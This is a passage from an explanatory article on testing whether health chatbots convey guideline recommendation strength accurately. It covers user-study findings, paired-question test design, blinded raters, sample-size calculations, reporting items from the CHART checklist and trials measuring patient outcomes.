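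Given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using those models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better at choosing an action than the group without an assigned chatbot, and that group had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

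Information was lost in both directions between people and the models. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out something important. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in at least roughly two-thirds of conversations, but people often didn't include it in their final answer. The models also made mistakes. When two people described almost the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

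All three models date from spring 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The participants also weren't ill, so they had less reason to be thorough. Bean and colleagues found that neither exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients reliably predicted how real people would do, and this finding is more likely to last. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about a topic while people using it scored below 20%.

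A developer can test understanding of grades in a similar way. Randomly assign people to read the old or the new answer about the kidney stone tablet, then ask them:

- Does the panel think nearly everyone in your position should take the tablet?
- How sure are researchers that it prevents stones?
- Out of 1,000 people, how many avoid a stone by taking it?
- What would you do, and why?

The correct answers to the first three questions are in the stored record. The fourth has no correct answer, but the reasons people give show whether they are refusing because they hate blood tests or because they think "conditional" means "useless". If half of the readers understood the old wording and the developer hopes that 60% will understand the new one, the developer needs nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

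### Questions that differ in one detail

The most useful test of the chatbot's own answers is to write down one expected change in advance, then ask two questions that differ in only one detail.

| Detail | Version A | Version B | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade | The record says "conditional" | The record says "strong" | The opening goes from a choice to a plain recommendation |
| Country | She lives in Ohio | She lives in Manchester | A different body's advice comes first |
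| Guideline date | The store has only the 2020 edition | It also has a 2026 edition that reverses the advice | The answer follows the 2026 edition |
| Preference | She says nothing about blood tests | She says she hates them | The answer discusses the blood tests; its figures stay the same |

The grade pairs work best with invented treatments. If testers change the grade of a well-known drug, the model may recall the real grade, and they can't tell whether it ignored the record or was influenced by what it remembered. Testers should also include pairs in which the answer shouldn't change, such as one that adds an irrelevant normal blood test. Otherwise, a model that changed its answers at random would get some credit.

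Testing how a model responds to pressure from a patient requires longer conversations. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend writing the patient's replies in advance, so that the model can ask questions and every model gets the same information. Two test conversations can use the same script until the last message, where one patient repeats a refusal and the other reports a new diagnosis.

The people who rate the wording should guess the strength and certainty from the answer alone, without seeing the grade, the model's name or which version of the rule produced the answer. If they guess "strong" as often for conditional recommendations as for strong ones, the wording has failed, however reasonable each answer sounds. Ideally, these raters include both clinicians and lay people, because the two groups may read "the panel suggests" differently. A different rater can compare the content with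 the record.

Testers should run every question several times with the same settings as the real product. They can then report both the average and how many pairs passed in every run. A chatbot that gives the right advice two times out of three is not reliable, but a single run would probably make it look reliable.

### How many questions are enough?

In the endoscopy study, GPT-5.2 worded 5 of 15 weak recommendations correctly (33%). The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 58%, based on a 95% confidence interval calculated by Wilson's method, which suits small samples.

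To choose a sample size, testers can use this formula, where *p* is the expected rate and *m* is the margin of error they will accept:

n = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *m*²

Estimating a rate near 50% with a margin of error of 10 percentage points takes 3.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01 = 96 items. A margin of 5 points takes four times as many, or 384. A developer who wants separate results for strong and conditional recommendations needs 96 items of each type for a 10-point margin.

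The items must be independent, so each must test a different recommendation rather than reword the same one. If the 64 emergency answers in the ChatGPT Health study had been independent, the interval around 51.6% would run from about 40% to 63%. But the answers came from only two scenarios, so the real uncertainty about emergencies in general is much larger. Repeated runs measure how consistent a chatbot is, but they don't increase the number of independent items.

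The test uses 96 pairs of each of the four kinds in the table, or 384 pairs in total. Each pair has two versions of a question, and the chatbot answers each version three times, which makes 384 × 2 × 3 = 2,304 answers. An automated grader can mark most of them if clinicians check a sample. That sample should include plenty of bad answers. The sample physicians used to check the grader built on BMJ Best Practice did not have many.

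Even 96 items are too few to rule out rare dangerous answers. If none of the 96 answers is dangerous, the true rate could still be about 3 in 100.

To compare an old rule with a new one, testers should ask the chatbot the same questions under each rule and look at where the verdicts differ. Fraile Navarro and colleagues compared answer formats this way. On the rewritten cases, the forced letter was right and the free answer wrong 68 times, and the reverse happened 22 times. If the format made no difference, the 90 disagreements would have split roughly evenly. Testers should examine the 22 as closely as the 68, because a net improvement of 46 could come from a new rule that fixes 68 oversold answers but makes 22 strong recommendations vague.

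Developers will also keep adjusting a rule until it passes the questions they have seen. They should set aside some test questions at the start and use them only after the rule's wording is final.

### What to report

CHART, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool, is a 2025 checklist for studies of chatbot health advice. Its 12 items cover the whole of a research report, from the title to the funding. For a test of evidence rules, the most important details to report are:

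- the exact model and version, the dates of testing, and whether web search or a guideline store was on
- the full system prompt, including the rule, and how the developers arrived at it
- every question, how the testers chose it, and whether each run began a new conversation
- the definition of a good answer, who judged it, what they could see and how often they agreed
- the reason for the sample size, and how the analysis handled repeated runs
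- results for each grade, with confidence intervals and a separate count of dangerous errors
- the funding, the testers' interests, and where others can get the data

Testers should report the edition of each guideline, the average length of the answers and the name of any automated grader, since each can change a score. Publishing a test's details also lets other people find its weaknesses. Ramaswamy and colleagues published their cases and said they had tried only one prompt template, which allowed another team to show how much the format mattered.

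### Effects on patients' health

None of these benchmarks follows real patients. HealthBench and Med Evidence Bench grade text, and Bean and colleagues measured participants' decisions about illnesses they didn't have. Zhao and colleagues state that a benchmark can't establish safety, effectiveness or benefit for patients, which requires studies in real care.

Such studies are hard to do because good advice changes only some people's decisions, and only some of those changes affect their health. In the invented statin example, 8 in 100 untreated people have a heart attack or stroke within ten years, compared with 6 in 100 treated people. If a better rule leads 10 more people in every 100 to take the drug, the overall rate falls by a tenth of that difference, from 8.0 to 7.8 per 100. A trial would need to follow about 285,000 people in each group for ten years to have an 80% chance of detecting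 that drop.

A smaller trial could measure earlier outcomes. Researchers could recruit people who face a real decision and randomly assign each of them to a chatbot with or without the rule. A few months later, they could check whether people understood the advice, made a choice that matched what they had said mattered to them, and kept to it, and whether anyone had delayed urgent care.

Rare harms would probably go undetected in a trial of that size too. Doctors already report suspected side effects of drugs, and a chatbot's maker could give them a similar way to report cases like that of the man who ate sodium bromide. With the patient's permission, the report should include the conversation, which the doctors in that case never saw.
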